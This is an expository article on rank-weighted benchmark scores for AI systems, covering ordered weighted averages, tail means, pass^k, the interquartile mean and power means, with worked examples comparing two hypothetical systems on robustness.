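# Rank-weighted benchmark scores: giving the worst results more weight when testing robustness

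## What is a rank-weighted benchmark score?

A rank-weighted benchmark score is a single number that summarises one AI system's results on a set of tests. To compute it, an evaluator ranks the results from worst to best, multiplies each by a weight set by its rank, and adds up the products. If the worse results get larger weights, a few bad results lower the score more than they would lower an ordinary average. Such scores could therefore be used to measure robustness, since a system can have a high average and still fail badly on some tasks or for some groups of users.

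A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Its initial results form a table with a row for each system being compared (a trained model, agent or learning algorithm) and a column for each task. Many evaluators have a system attempt each task several times, so a cell can hold more than one outcome. Each attempt is called a run, and runs differ because both training and answer generation involve chance. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, has 26 tasks, and each model attempts each task eight times, which gives 208 outcomes per model.

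Few readers want 208 numbers per model, so benchmark builders reduce the table to one number for each system, usually by averaging. An average is easy to explain and uses every result. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe average success rates as the dominant way to evaluate AI agents and acknowledge that these rates give developers a clear target to optimise. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a prominent current example, which combines nine evaluations, with one to five repeats of each, into a weighted average of four categories that count for 25% each.

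Even a plain average involves a choice of weights. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that it implicitly treats every test item as equally valuable. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents on workplace tasks, instead gives equal weight to each of six occupational domains, so one of its 11 human-resources tasks counts for about twice as much as one of its 23 procurement tasks. The stated reason is that readiness for production requires competence in every domain. Equal weights don't guarantee that competence, because under any average of this kind a very good result in one domain can make up for a very bad one in another.

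### The definition and a worked example

Suppose a system has $n$ outcomes. Write them in order as $x_{(1)} \le x_{(2)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, so that $x_{(1)}$ is the worst. The rank-weighted score is

$$S = w_1 x_{(1)} + w_2 x_{(2)} + \dots + w_n x_{(n)},$$

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. The score is tail-weighted if the weights never increase from the worst outcome to the best. (Equal weights give back the ordinary mean, and other choices give the minimum, the median and much else.)

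Suppose two systems are tested on five tasks. System A scores 95, 92, 90, 88 and 30, and system B scores 80, 78, 76, 74 and 72. A has the higher mean, 79 to B's 76. A rank-weighted score could instead give each system's worst result a weight of 5/15, the next worst 4/15, and so on up to its best result, which gets 1/15.

| Place in the order | Weight (fifteenths) | A's outcome | Product for A | B's outcome | Product for B |
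|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 5 | 30 | 150 | 72 | 360 |
| Second worst | 4 | 88 | 352 | 74 | 296 |
| Middle | 3 | 90 | 270 | 76 | 228 |
| Second best | 2 | 92 | 184 | 78 | 156 |
| Best | 1 | 95 | 95 | 80 | 80 |
| Sum | 15 | | 1,051 | | 1,120 |
| Score (sum ÷ 15) | | | 70.1 | | 74.7 |

The weights reverse the order, lowering A's score by almost nine points from its mean and B's by slightly more than one. To stay ahead of B, A has to score above 15 on its weak task under the mean, but about 44 under these weights.

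The weights belong to places in the ranking of a system's scores, not to particular tasks. Suppose system C has the same five scores as A, but with its 30 on the first task and its 95 on the last. C's rank-weighted score is also 70.1. If an evaluator instead fixed the weight of 5/15 to the last task, 4/15 to the fourth and so on, A would still get 70.1, but C would get 87.4 because its 30 falls on the task with the smallest weight. Most work on weighting benchmarks concerns task weights like these. Haupt and colleagues derive them from how much society values an item, how easily developers can improve on it and how noisy it is, while *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks whose users choose their own. Task weights suit an evaluator who knows in advance which tasks matter most, while place weights suit one who mainly wants to avoid a bad failure on any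 task.

DeepMind (2020) constructed a more extreme pair of hypothetical agents to show what an average leaves out. They are scored on twenty tasks, with 100% standing for human performance. The first agent scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on the other eight, for a mean of 240%. The second scores 150% on every task, so its mean is lower, but it is above human level on all twenty tasks and the first agent on only twelve. With weights that fall in equal steps from 20/210 for the worst task to 1/210 for the best, the first agent scores about 126% and the second still scores 150%. The example resembles results on Atari video games at the time. According to the *Agent57* paper, earlier agents had reached good averages by doing outstandingly on many games, despite doing very poorly on several of the hardest.

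*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model that does poorly on any one task in an averaged suite may have little chance of ranking well, which favours well-rounded models over specialists that some users would prefer. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that averages are too lenient, but both can be right. A's weak task lowers its mean by about 12 points compared with its level elsewhere, enough for it to lose to an equally strong rival without a weak spot, but not to B. Tail weights penalise weak tasks even more, so they make little sense for someone who will only ever use a system for its best task.

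Changing the summary rule doesn't always change the order either. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) ranked image models by mean accuracy and by several alternatives. For some weighted means and for the geometric mean, which penalises low scores somewhat more, the rank correlation with the ordinary mean was above 0.95. None of these rules singled out each model's own worst tasks, so the result doesn't show how tail weights would have affected the ranking. But it is a reason to expect reversals mainly when one system's scores are more uneven than another's, as with A and B.

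### Two things called rank

In a rank-weighted score, an outcome's rank is its place among *one system's own outcomes*. A's 30 is in the lowest place because A did better on its other four tasks, and B's results don't affect that. In benchmarking, "rank" can also mean a between-system rank, which is a *system's* place among its rivals on one task. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark of image models, uses between-system ranks. It ranks the models on each metric, with 1 for the best, and averages those ranks over metrics and then over tasks.

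In the running example, the two uses produce different winners. A beats B on the first four tasks and loses on the fifth, so A comes first, with an average between-system rank of 1.2 against B's 1.8. The 42-point gap on the fifth task counts the same as each 14- or 15-point gap on the others.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calls a summary rule ordinal if it uses only which model beats which on each task, and cardinal if it also uses the sizes of the scores. Averaging between-system ranks is ordinal. A rank-weighted score is cardinal despite its name, because it sums the scores themselves and uses their order only to set the weights.

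### Putting outcomes on one scale

Sorting A's five scores makes sense only if a 30 on one task is worse than an 88 on another. The running example assumes that all the scores share a scale from 0 to 100, but real tasks often have no common scale. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a return (the total reward an agent collects) of 50 might be excellent on one task and poor on another. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) lists reference scores for simulated humanoid robots. Random actions earn about 273 on the crawling task and about 2 on the running task, and the reference for success is 700 on both. A robot that earns 273 on each is at chance level in crawling but about 39% of the way from chance to success in running.

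The usual remedy is normalisation, which rescales each task between two reference points. If $s$ is the raw score, $f$ the lower reference and $h$ the upper one, the normalised score is

$$z = \frac{s - f}{h - f},$$

so that the lower reference becomes 0 and the upper one becomes 1 (or 100). The lower reference is usually what a random or trivial policy would get. Practice varies more at the upper end.

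- **The maximum possible score.** Hugging Face, which ran a public leaderboard of open language models, describes this choice in Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*: random guessing earns 0 points and a perfect score 100.
- **A human reference.** This is common for Atari games, and the percentages in DeepMind's example are of this kind. Scores above 100% are possible.
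- **The best result known to be attainable.** *Apodex Discovery* (2026) takes its ceiling from an oracle or from the strongest recorded solution.

Normalisation matters more for a sorted score than for a plain average, because it can change which outcome counts as the worst. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right on a test with two options per question and 50% on a test with four. Its raw score is lower on the four-option test, so that test gets the heaviest weight. But guessing earns 50% with two options and 25% with four. After normalisation against chance, the model scores 20 on the two-option test and 33 on the four-option test, so the heaviest weight moves to the two-option test.

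Some evaluators also clip scores, setting anything below the lower reference to 0 and anything above the upper one to 1. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* does this, whereas the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) keeps values outside the range. The lower clip matters most for a tail-weighted score, because it makes a system that does far worse than chance look the same as one that guesses. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, whose developers raised the upper references as stronger models appeared, also cautions that normalised totals are directly comparable only if they use the same set of references. The choice of references can even change which system scores highest.

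### Three meanings of robustness

People usually put extra weight on bad results because they want a robust system, but "robust" can mean several things. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) notes that different research communities understand the word in ways that overlap only a little. For benchmark scores, we need to distinguish three meanings: steady performance over repeated runs of the same task, similar performance across different tasks or groups of people, and resistance to an adversary who is trying to make the system fail.

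An agent can be perfectly steady across runs yet uneven across tasks, or the reverse. Rabanser and colleagues observe that two agents can have the same accuracy although one always fails on the same few tasks and the other fails on different tasks from run to run. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. The steady agent fails the same two tasks in every run. The erratic agent fails a different pair in each run, so it fails every task exactly once. Both succeed in 40 of 50 attempts. With weights that fall in equal steps from the worst outcome to the best, as in the running example, their scores depend on what the evaluator sorts.

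| Summary | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sort the runs of each task, then average over tasks | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Average the runs of each task, then sort the tasks | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The steady agent scores higher if the evaluator sorts runs, but the erratic agent scores higher if the evaluator sorts tasks. Sorting all 50 outcomes together gives both agents the same score, because each has ten zeros and forty ones. A report of a rank-weighted score therefore has to state what the evaluator sorted and what the evaluator averaged beforehand. Rabanser and colleagues measure steadiness separately, by averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $p$ is a task's success rate. The steady agent gets a perfect 1 on this measure and the erratic agent gets 0.36.

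Those authors use "robustness" more narrowly, to mean that an agent keeps up its performance when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rephrases a request. This is close to evenness, but across conditions or wordings instead of tasks, and an evaluator can sort the outcomes in the same way.

A rank-weighted score may miss the worst failure an attacker could find, because however the weights are chosen, they apply only to results the benchmark collected. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial robustness by intent. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has modified to mislead the model, while non-adversarial robustness concerns changes without malice, such as sensor noise or bad weather. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their study.

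### Where the idea comes from

The formula is much older than its use on AI benchmarks. Yager (1988) introduced it in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking* for decisions in which each option has a grade on several criteria. A rule for such decisions can require an option to satisfy all the criteria (a logical AND, so only the lowest grade matters) or at least one (a logical OR, so only the highest matters). Yager's ordered weighted averages, or OWA operators, range between these two extremes. Emrouznejad and Marra (2014), in *Ordered Weighted Averaging Operators 1988–2014*, reproduce the definition, which assigns each weight to a position in the sorted list rather than to a particular element. Yager sorted from largest to smallest, so readers who take weights from this literature usually have to reverse them. The running example's weights are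 a standard choice in this literature. *Fuzzy granular approximation classifier* (2022) lists the pattern as "additive" and treats the resulting average as a softer version of the minimum.

*RIGA* (2023) explains that researchers in social choice, the theory of collective decisions, use OWA operators to favour balanced solutions. When the weights fall strictly from the worst result to the best, moving points from a system's stronger task to a weaker one raises its score, provided the gap between the two narrows, while its mean stays the same. For example, moving ten points from A's best task to its worst leaves the mean at 79 but raises the rank-weighted score from 70.1 to 71.7.

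Economists studying gambles arrived at a similar formula. Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, developed what is now called rank-dependent utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the other outcomes. Diecidue and Wakker (2001), in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*, illustrate it with a pessimist who faces equal chances of 30, 20 and 10. The pessimist gives half of their attention to the 10, a third to the 20 and a sixth to the 30, which is the running example's pattern for three outcomes. If the 20 becomes a 0, the 10 gets less attention because it is no longer the worst outcome, even though its size and probability haven't changed.

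Diecidue and Wakker offer two readings of such weights. A pessimist may overestimate how often bad outcomes happen, or may know the probabilities and decide that bad outcomes deserve more attention. Only the second reading fits benchmarks well. A weight of 5/15 on A's worst task expresses how much the evaluator cares about bad results, not an estimate that users will meet that task a third of the time. The weight depends only on the result's rank, not on how bad the result is. If A scored 5 on that task instead of 30, its overall score would drop, but the weight would still be 5/15. Diecidue and Wakker acknowledge that people's attention probably does depend on how much worse an outcome is, but they defend using order alone as a pragmatic compromise that keeps the theory simple enough to make specific predictions.

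## How do the weights produce a mean, a minimum, a quantile or a tail mean?

Most summaries that evaluators already use are rank-weighted scores, and they differ only in their weights. The mean weights all outcomes equally, the minimum puts all the weight on the worst one, and the median puts it all on the middle one. A tail mean averages the worst fraction of the outcomes, so it weights those equally and gives the rest no weight. The table shows the weights for five outcomes and the resulting scores for system A (30, 88, 90, 92 and 95, from worst to best) and system B (72, 74, 76, 78 and 80).

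| Summary | Weights, from worst to best | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 79 | 76 |
| Minimum | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 30 | 72 |
| Median | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 90 | 76 |
| Maximum | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 95 | 80 |
| Mean of the worst two | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0 | 59 | 73 |
| Linear | 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15, 1/15 | 70.1 | 74.7 |
| Geometric, ratio 1/2 | 16/31, 8/31, 4/31, 2/31, 1/31 | 58.8 | 73.7 |
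| Expected worst of two draws | 4/10, 3/10, 2/10, 1/10, 0 | 65.6 | 74.0 |
| Interquartile mean | 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 90 | 76 |

A scores 42 points lower than B at the worst place and only 14 or 15 points higher at each of the others. B therefore wins whenever the worst place carries more than about a quarter of the weight, however the evaluator divides the rest. The mean of the worst four outcomes gives the worst place exactly a quarter of the weight, and the two systems tie at 75.

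### Linear and geometric weights

The mean treats A's failure like any other result and the minimum looks at nothing else, so an evaluator may want something in between. Linear weights, which the running example has used so far, fall in equal steps:

$$w_i = \frac{2(n-i+1)}{n(n+1)}.$$

Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, apply weights like these to recommender systems, where each outcome is how well the system serves one user. They call any score with non-increasing weights a generalized Gini welfare function, after the Gini index of income inequality, and linear weights are the case that corresponds to the index itself. (Their definition sets the largest weight to 1 instead of making the weights sum to one. This changes the scale of the scores but not the order of systems tested on the same tasks.)

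With geometric weights, each weight is a fixed multiple $r$ of the one before it, where $r$ lies between 0 and 1:

$$w_i = \frac{(1-r)\,r^{\,i-1}}{1-r^n}.$$

The score is close to the mean when the ratio is near 1 and close to the minimum when it is near 0. In the running example, B overtakes A once the ratio falls below about 0.88, so even a gradual decline in the weights is enough to reverse the order of A and B.

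Geometric weights with a very small ratio can also break ties that the minimum can't. If two systems have the same worst outcome, their minimums are equal, but geometric weights rank them by their second worst outcomes, then by their third if those are also equal. *An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2018) notes that ordered weighted averages approach this rule, called leximin, as the differences between the weights become extreme.

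### The worst of several attempts

The weights can also come from a question about use: if people try a system $k$ times, how bad should they expect the worst result to be? Suppose an evaluator has $n$ outcomes and draws $k$ of them at random without putting any back. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible draws, all equally likely. The outcome in position $i$ from the bottom is the worst of the draw when the draw contains it and takes its other $k-1$ members from the $n-i$ outcomes above it. That happens in $\binom{n-i}{k-1}$ of the draws, so the average worst outcome is a rank-weighted score with weights

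$$w_i = \frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Setting $k = 1$ gives the mean, and $k = n$ gives the minimum. The worst outcome gets a weight of $k/n$. The best $k-1$ outcomes get zero weight, because none of them can be the worst of $k$ draws.

For $k = 2$, the expected worst of two draws is the mean minus half the average gap between two outcomes, because the smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them. A's ten possible pairs have an average gap of 26.8, so its score drops from 79 to 65.6. B's average gap is only 4, so its score drops from 76 to 74. The Gini index is essentially this half-gap as a fraction of the mean, which is why the nearly identical linear weights are named after it.

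Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) call this measure Worst@k in *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios*. They ran language models on 74 dental test cases ten times each, sampled $k$ of each case's ten scores at random, took the lowest and averaged over the cases. The formula gives the same average without sampling. For $k = 5$, the six worst scores get weights of 126, 70, 35, 15, 5 and 1 out of 252, so half the weight falls on the worst attempt.

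Many agent benchmarks record only success or failure. If a system succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts, its sorted outcomes are $n-c$ zeros followed by $c$ ones. Only the ones contribute to the score, which is therefore the sum of the top $c$ weights:

$$\sum_{i=n-c+1}^{n} \frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The right-hand side follows because the worst of $k$ attempts is a success only if all $k$ succeed, which is true of $\binom{c}{k}$ of the draws. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced this measure as pass^k, the chance that all $k$ independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the $k$ attempts succeeds. That is the expected *best* of $k$ draws, so its weights rise towards the best outcome. When $k$ equals the number of attempts made, pass^k is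 the minimum. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) writes it as each task's lowest result over its two or three trials, averaged over tasks.

Because pass^k sorts the runs within each task, it penalises inconsistency. The steady agent from the previous section has a pass^2 of 0.80, the same as its plain success rate. The erratic agent, which succeeds in four of five attempts at every task, drops to 0.60.

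The measure falls quickly as $k$ grows. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Its pass@8 is 100%, because two failures can't fill eight draws, but its pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. They read this too literally, as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, that chance would be 16.8%. The formula gives this figure only on average over many sets of ten trials. It returns 100% when all ten succeed, 20% when nine do, 2.2% when eight do and zero otherwise, and these values, weighted by their probabilities, average 16.8%.

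*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of agents in business workflows, gives the τ-bench formula and a simpler one that raises the observed success rate to the power $k$. The simpler formula is equivalent to drawing trials with replacement. With $k = 8$, it gives 16.8% for 8 successes in 10. It is too optimistic on average, although its result looks more sensible in this instance. For an agent with a true success rate of 80% and ten trials, its average value is about 29%. The two formulas converge as the number of trials grows, and for 16 successes in 20 the τ-bench formula already gives 10.2%.

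### Moving points from better results to worse ones

Evaluators who want an even system need a summary score that doesn't fall just because results become more even. Economists test for this with a Pigou–Dalton transfer, which *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (2024) defines as one that moves income from a richer person to a poorer one without changing anyone's rank. The benchmark version moves $d$ points from a better outcome to a worse one.

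Let the worse outcome be in position $i$ and the better one in position $j$, so that $i < j$. If the order stays the same, each outcome keeps its weight. The score gains $w_i d$ and loses $w_j d$, so it changes by

$$(w_i - w_j)\,d.$$

If the weights never increase from the worst outcome to the best, then $w_i \ge w_j$ and the transfer can't lower the score. Conversely, if some worse position has a smaller weight than some better one, a transfer between those two positions lowers the score whenever the outcomes are far enough apart to allow it. So a rank-weighted score passes the test exactly when it is tail-weighted.

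A larger transfer may move an outcome past a third one. In the previous section's example, moving ten points from A's best task to its worst lowers the best score from 95 to 85, below three of A's other scores. The result still holds as long as the two outcomes involved don't overtake each other, because an evaluator can split the transfer into small steps, ending a step whenever two outcomes tie. Swapping the ranks of tied outcomes doesn't change the score.

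A single quantile fails the test unless it is the minimum, because it gives all its weight to one result and none to the worse ones. If one point moves from A's 90 to its 30, the outcomes become 31, 88, 89, 92 and 95. The median falls from 90 to 89, even though the results are more even and the mean is unchanged. A developer could also make the reverse trade, raising the median by two points while the worst result falls from 30 to 28.

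The test assumes that a point is worth the same on both tasks. If normalisation hasn't made this true, a transfer that looks neutral may make a system better or worse overall, so passing the test means less.

### What each summary ignores

The minimum depends only on the worst result, so one broken test can determine it. A system that scored 30 on all five tasks would have the same minimum as A, even though A does well on four of them.

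A quantile doesn't measure how bad the scores below it are. If A's two worst scores were replaced with zeros, its median would still be 90. Lower quantiles have the same problem. If an evaluator reports the tenth worst of a system's 100 outcomes, the nine below it could all be 40 or all be 0. In *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, Acerbi (2001) makes the same criticism of value at risk, the quantile that banks use to describe possible losses. An investor who relies on it considers only the threshold at which the worst losses begin, not how large those losses are.

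A tail mean averages the results below the threshold and leaves out everything above it. A system that scored 30 and then 88 four times would match A's worst-two mean of 59, and so would a system that scored 59 twice and 100 three times. Unevenness inside the tail also has no effect, since 59 and 59 count the same as 30 and 88. Holland and Haress (2021), in *Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses*, consider the tail mean very restrictive because it gives every loss past the cut-off exactly the same weight. The tail mean passes the transfer test only in the weak sense that a transfer never lowers it.

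Tied outcomes create a trap in computing a tail mean. There are two common definitions: the average of the worst fraction $a$ of outcomes, and the average of all outcomes at or below the quantile at $a$. For continuous scores they agree. Now take ten pass/fail trials with eight successes and let $a$ be 30%. The worst three outcomes are two failures and a success, which average 0.33. But the 30% quantile is already a success, so every outcome is at or below it, and the second definition gives 0.8. Acerbi uses the first, under the name expected shortfall, and warns that the second isn't a sound measure of risk in general. (Acerbi's name for the second is conditional value at risk, but many later papers use that name for the first.)

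If the worst fraction isn't a whole number of outcomes, the first definition counts only part of one. A quarter of five outcomes is 1.25, so the mean of A's worst quarter includes all of the 30 and a quarter of the 88. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a mean of 41.6 for A, compared with 72.4 for B.

Tail means are also the building blocks of every other tail-weighted score. Let $T_i$ be the mean of the worst $i$ outcomes, and set $w_{n+1} = 0$. Do and Usunier rewrite the weighted sum in terms of running totals of the sorted outcomes, and dividing each total by the number of outcomes in it gives

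$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,(w_i - w_{i+1})\,T_i.$$

The coefficients sum to one, and none is negative if the weights don't increase. The score is then a weighted average of the tail means, and a large drop in weight after position $i$ emphasizes the worst $i$ outcomes.

| Worst outcomes included | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's tail mean | 30 | 59 | 69.3 | 75 | 79 |
| B's tail mean | 72 | 73 | 74 | 75 | 76 |
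| Coefficient under linear weights | 1/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 | 4/15 | 5/15 |

Multiplying along the columns gives 70.1 for A and 74.7 for B, as before. The tail mean gives no weight to results above its cut-off, but the formula also lets us mix it with the ordinary mean. Every result then has some weight, and readers can see both means. Do and Usunier use such a mix for recommender systems, with one number that sets the balance between the worst-off users and all users. In our example, an equal mix of the worst-two mean and the full mean gives 69 for A and 74.5 for B.

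### Weights for a benchmark of any size

So far the weights have belonged to a fixed number of outcomes. To use the same rule on 5 tasks and on 50, an evaluator needs a weighting *function*. Let $Q(p)$ be the quantile function, which gives the outcome below which a fraction $p$ of outcomes falls, and let $\varphi(p)$ be the weight at that point. The score becomes

$$S = \int_0^1 \varphi(p)\,Q(p)\,dp.$$

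*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) lists the weighting functions for the mean, a quantile, a tail mean and an interval of quantiles. It uses losses, so the worst results are the highest values. The functions below are for scores, where the worst results are the lowest values.

| Summary | Weighting function $\varphi(p)$ |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1 everywhere |
| Quantile at $a$ | A spike at $p = a$ |
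| Mean of the worst fraction $a$ | $1/a$ up to $p = a$, then 0 |
| Expected worst of $k$ draws | $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ |
| Interquartile mean | 2 between 0.25 and 0.75, 0 elsewhere |

The chance that all $k$ draws land above the fraction $p$ is $(1-p)^k$. The rate at which this chance falls as $p$ rises is the density of the worst draw, which gives the fourth row. In welfare economics, *The Social Welfare Implications of the Zenga Index* (2020) gives $(k+1)(1-p)^k$ as the weight that a generalised Gini index attaches to incomes, which is the same function for the worst of $k+1$ draws. In finance, *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* (2018) discusses MINVAR, a risk measure that Cherny and Madan proposed in 2009, which is also based on the expected worst of several draws.

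Acerbi calls these integrals spectral risk measures when $\varphi$ is non-negative, never increases from the worst outcome to the best, and has a total weight of one. The main theorem is that the integral is a *coherent* risk measure exactly when $\varphi$ meets these conditions. A coherent measure meets four requirements from financial mathematics. Three are mild: better outcomes can't mean more risk, doubling all outcomes doubles the risk, and adding a sure gain lowers the risk by that amount. The fourth is that the risk of two portfolios combined is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

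This last requirement has a counterpart in benchmarks. System C from the previous section has A's scores with the first and last tasks swapped, so each system is weak on a task where the other is strong. Suppose users send half of their requests on every task to each system. The average scores on the five tasks are then 62.5, 92, 90, 88 and 62.5. Under linear weights the combination scores 73.2, better than the 70.1 of either system alone, because neither the first nor the last task now has a very low score. But its median is 88, lower than the 90 of either system alone. A quantile can therefore be lower for a combination that removes the worst failures.

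The continuous form also shows that linear weights keep nearly the same meaning as a benchmark grows: the worst fifth of the tasks gets 33% of the weight with 5 tasks and 36% with 50. Geometric weights with a fixed ratio become concentrated on a smaller fraction of the tasks. At a ratio of 1/2, the worst task gets about half the weight whether there are 5 tasks or 50, and with 50 tasks the worst three get 87.5%. To give the worst fifth of 50 tasks the same share as the worst fifth of 5, an evaluator would have to raise the ratio to about 0.93. A pass^k score, by contrast, changes meaning if $k$ grows with the number of attempts, because it then requires a longer streak of successes.

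Acerbi finds no purely financial reason to prefer one admissible weighting function over another and leaves the choice to each investor's attitude to risk. Functions can still be compared by how strongly they favour the tail, which *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024) interprets as a Gini coefficient of the weighting function itself. The coefficient is 0 for the mean, $1-a$ for the mean of the worst fraction $a$, and $(k-1)/(k+1)$ for the expected worst of $k$ draws. By this measure, the expected worst of two draws favours the tail as strongly as the mean of the worst two-thirds, and the expected worst of nine draws as strongly as the mean of the worst fifth. This equivalence may help evaluators who find it easier to say how many attempts must go well than to choose a cut-off.

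### The interquartile mean

The interquartile mean discards the worst and best quarters of the outcomes and averages the rest. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems write fast low-level code for computer chips, defines it by integrating the quantile function from 0.25 to 0.75. For five outcomes, this gives weights of 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) instead averages all outcomes between the first and third quartiles. With five outcomes, this usually gives the middle three equal weights. Under both definitions, A scores 90 and B scores 76, the same as their medians.

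Its popularity in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, owes much to Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They note that training is so expensive that researchers commonly run each algorithm only three to ten times per task, and the results vary a lot from run to run. With so little data, the two usual summaries, the mean and the median, both do badly. One or two tasks can dominate the mean. On one Atari game, for example, two of the algorithms in the paper scored more than 50 times the human level. The median resists such outliers, but it depends on only one or two tasks and doesn't change even if nearly half the tasks have a score of zero.

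To measure the problem, they trained each of several algorithms 100 times on the 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from this pool. They estimated that measuring a median satisfactorily would take about 50 to 100 runs. Medians from few runs were also biased. For one algorithm, SPR, the expected median from three runs differed by 0.05 from the median from 100 runs, on a scale where 1 is human performance. For the interquartile mean, the difference was 0.006. The interquartile mean also had much narrower confidence intervals and required far fewer runs to detect a real improvement.

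Part of the gain comes from pooling all runs on all tasks into one list before trimming, as Agarwal and colleagues do, so that the interquartile mean uses half of all the runs. The rest comes from trimming itself, which reduces error when extreme results are common, as they are on Atari. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the plain mean is more efficient for data closer to a normal distribution. This is a good argument for the interquartile mean if a researcher wants to know whether one training algorithm typically beats another and has only five runs.

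It doesn't carry over to the robustness of a system, which is easy to miss because "robust" has two meanings. In statistics, a *robust summary* is one that a few extreme results barely affect, whereas a *robust system* is one that doesn't produce extremely bad results. A robust summary can therefore hide a system's lack of robustness. A's interquartile mean stays at 90 whether its worst score is 30, 0 or 87. DeepMind's hypothetical agent that scores zero on eight of twenty tasks has an interquartile mean of 230%, compared with 150% for the agent that beats humans on every task.

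In *SUN* (2026), a reinforcement-learning paper, one version of the method collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes. It ranked second by the interquartile mean but fifth by median coverage, because the interquartile mean excluded the collapsed runs. *SUN* treats this as a reason to use the interquartile mean, because it describes typical performance without letting either tail dominate. But someone relying on a single run would want to know about the collapses.

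Trimming is easiest to defend when the discarded results are accidents, such as an unlucky run that a researcher can repeat. But when the list combines tasks and runs, the worst quarter can consist of whole tasks on which a system always fails. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) raise this objection about Atari 100k in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They averaged the scores of four earlier agents on each game, and on six games the average was below 10% of the human level. A quarter of the 26 games is 6.5, so games like these could fill almost all of the discarded quarter. They also found that DIAMOND, an agent that led on almost all the standard aggregates, was the weakest of the agents they compared on the 13 games that were hardest for the earlier agents relative to humans.

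Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores alongside the interquartile mean. For readers who care about progress on the hardest tasks, they also suggest the mean of the bottom 25% of runs, which they call Difficulty Progress. This tail mean covers the lower of the two parts that the interquartile mean leaves out. It uses half as many runs as the interquartile mean, so it will usually be less precise. A has an interquartile mean of 90 and a Difficulty Progress of 41.6, while B has 76 and 72.4.

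## What if low scores are penalised by their size instead of their rank?

Rank weights depend only on the order of the scores, so the worst result gets the same weight whether it is a 5 or a 30. An evaluator who thinks the 5 deserves more attention can make the penalty depend on the score itself, which also removes the need for sorting. One way is to transform every score with a function that is steep for low scores and flatter for high ones, average the results, and then reverse the transformation. Another is to set a target and penalise only the scores below it, according to the size of the shortfall.

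### Power means

The most common transformation raises each score to a power. For $n$ positive outcomes, the power mean with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

An exponent of $p = 1$ gives the ordinary mean, and lower exponents give more influence to low scores. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of the product of the scores. At $p = -1$ it gives the harmonic mean, which is $n$ divided by the sum of the reciprocals $1/x_i$. As $p$ goes to minus infinity, the formula approaches the lowest score.

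| Summary | Exponent | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 1 | 79 | 76 |
| Geometric mean | 0 (limit) | 73.0 | 75.9 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 64.8 | 75.9 |
| Power mean | −5 | 41.3 | 75.7 |
| Minimum | −∞ (limit) | 30 | 72 |

B overtakes A once the exponent falls below about 0.44. At an exponent of −5, A's power mean depends almost entirely on its worst score. Even with unlimited scores on the other four tasks, A's power mean couldn't exceed $5^{1/5}$ times its worst score, or 41.4.

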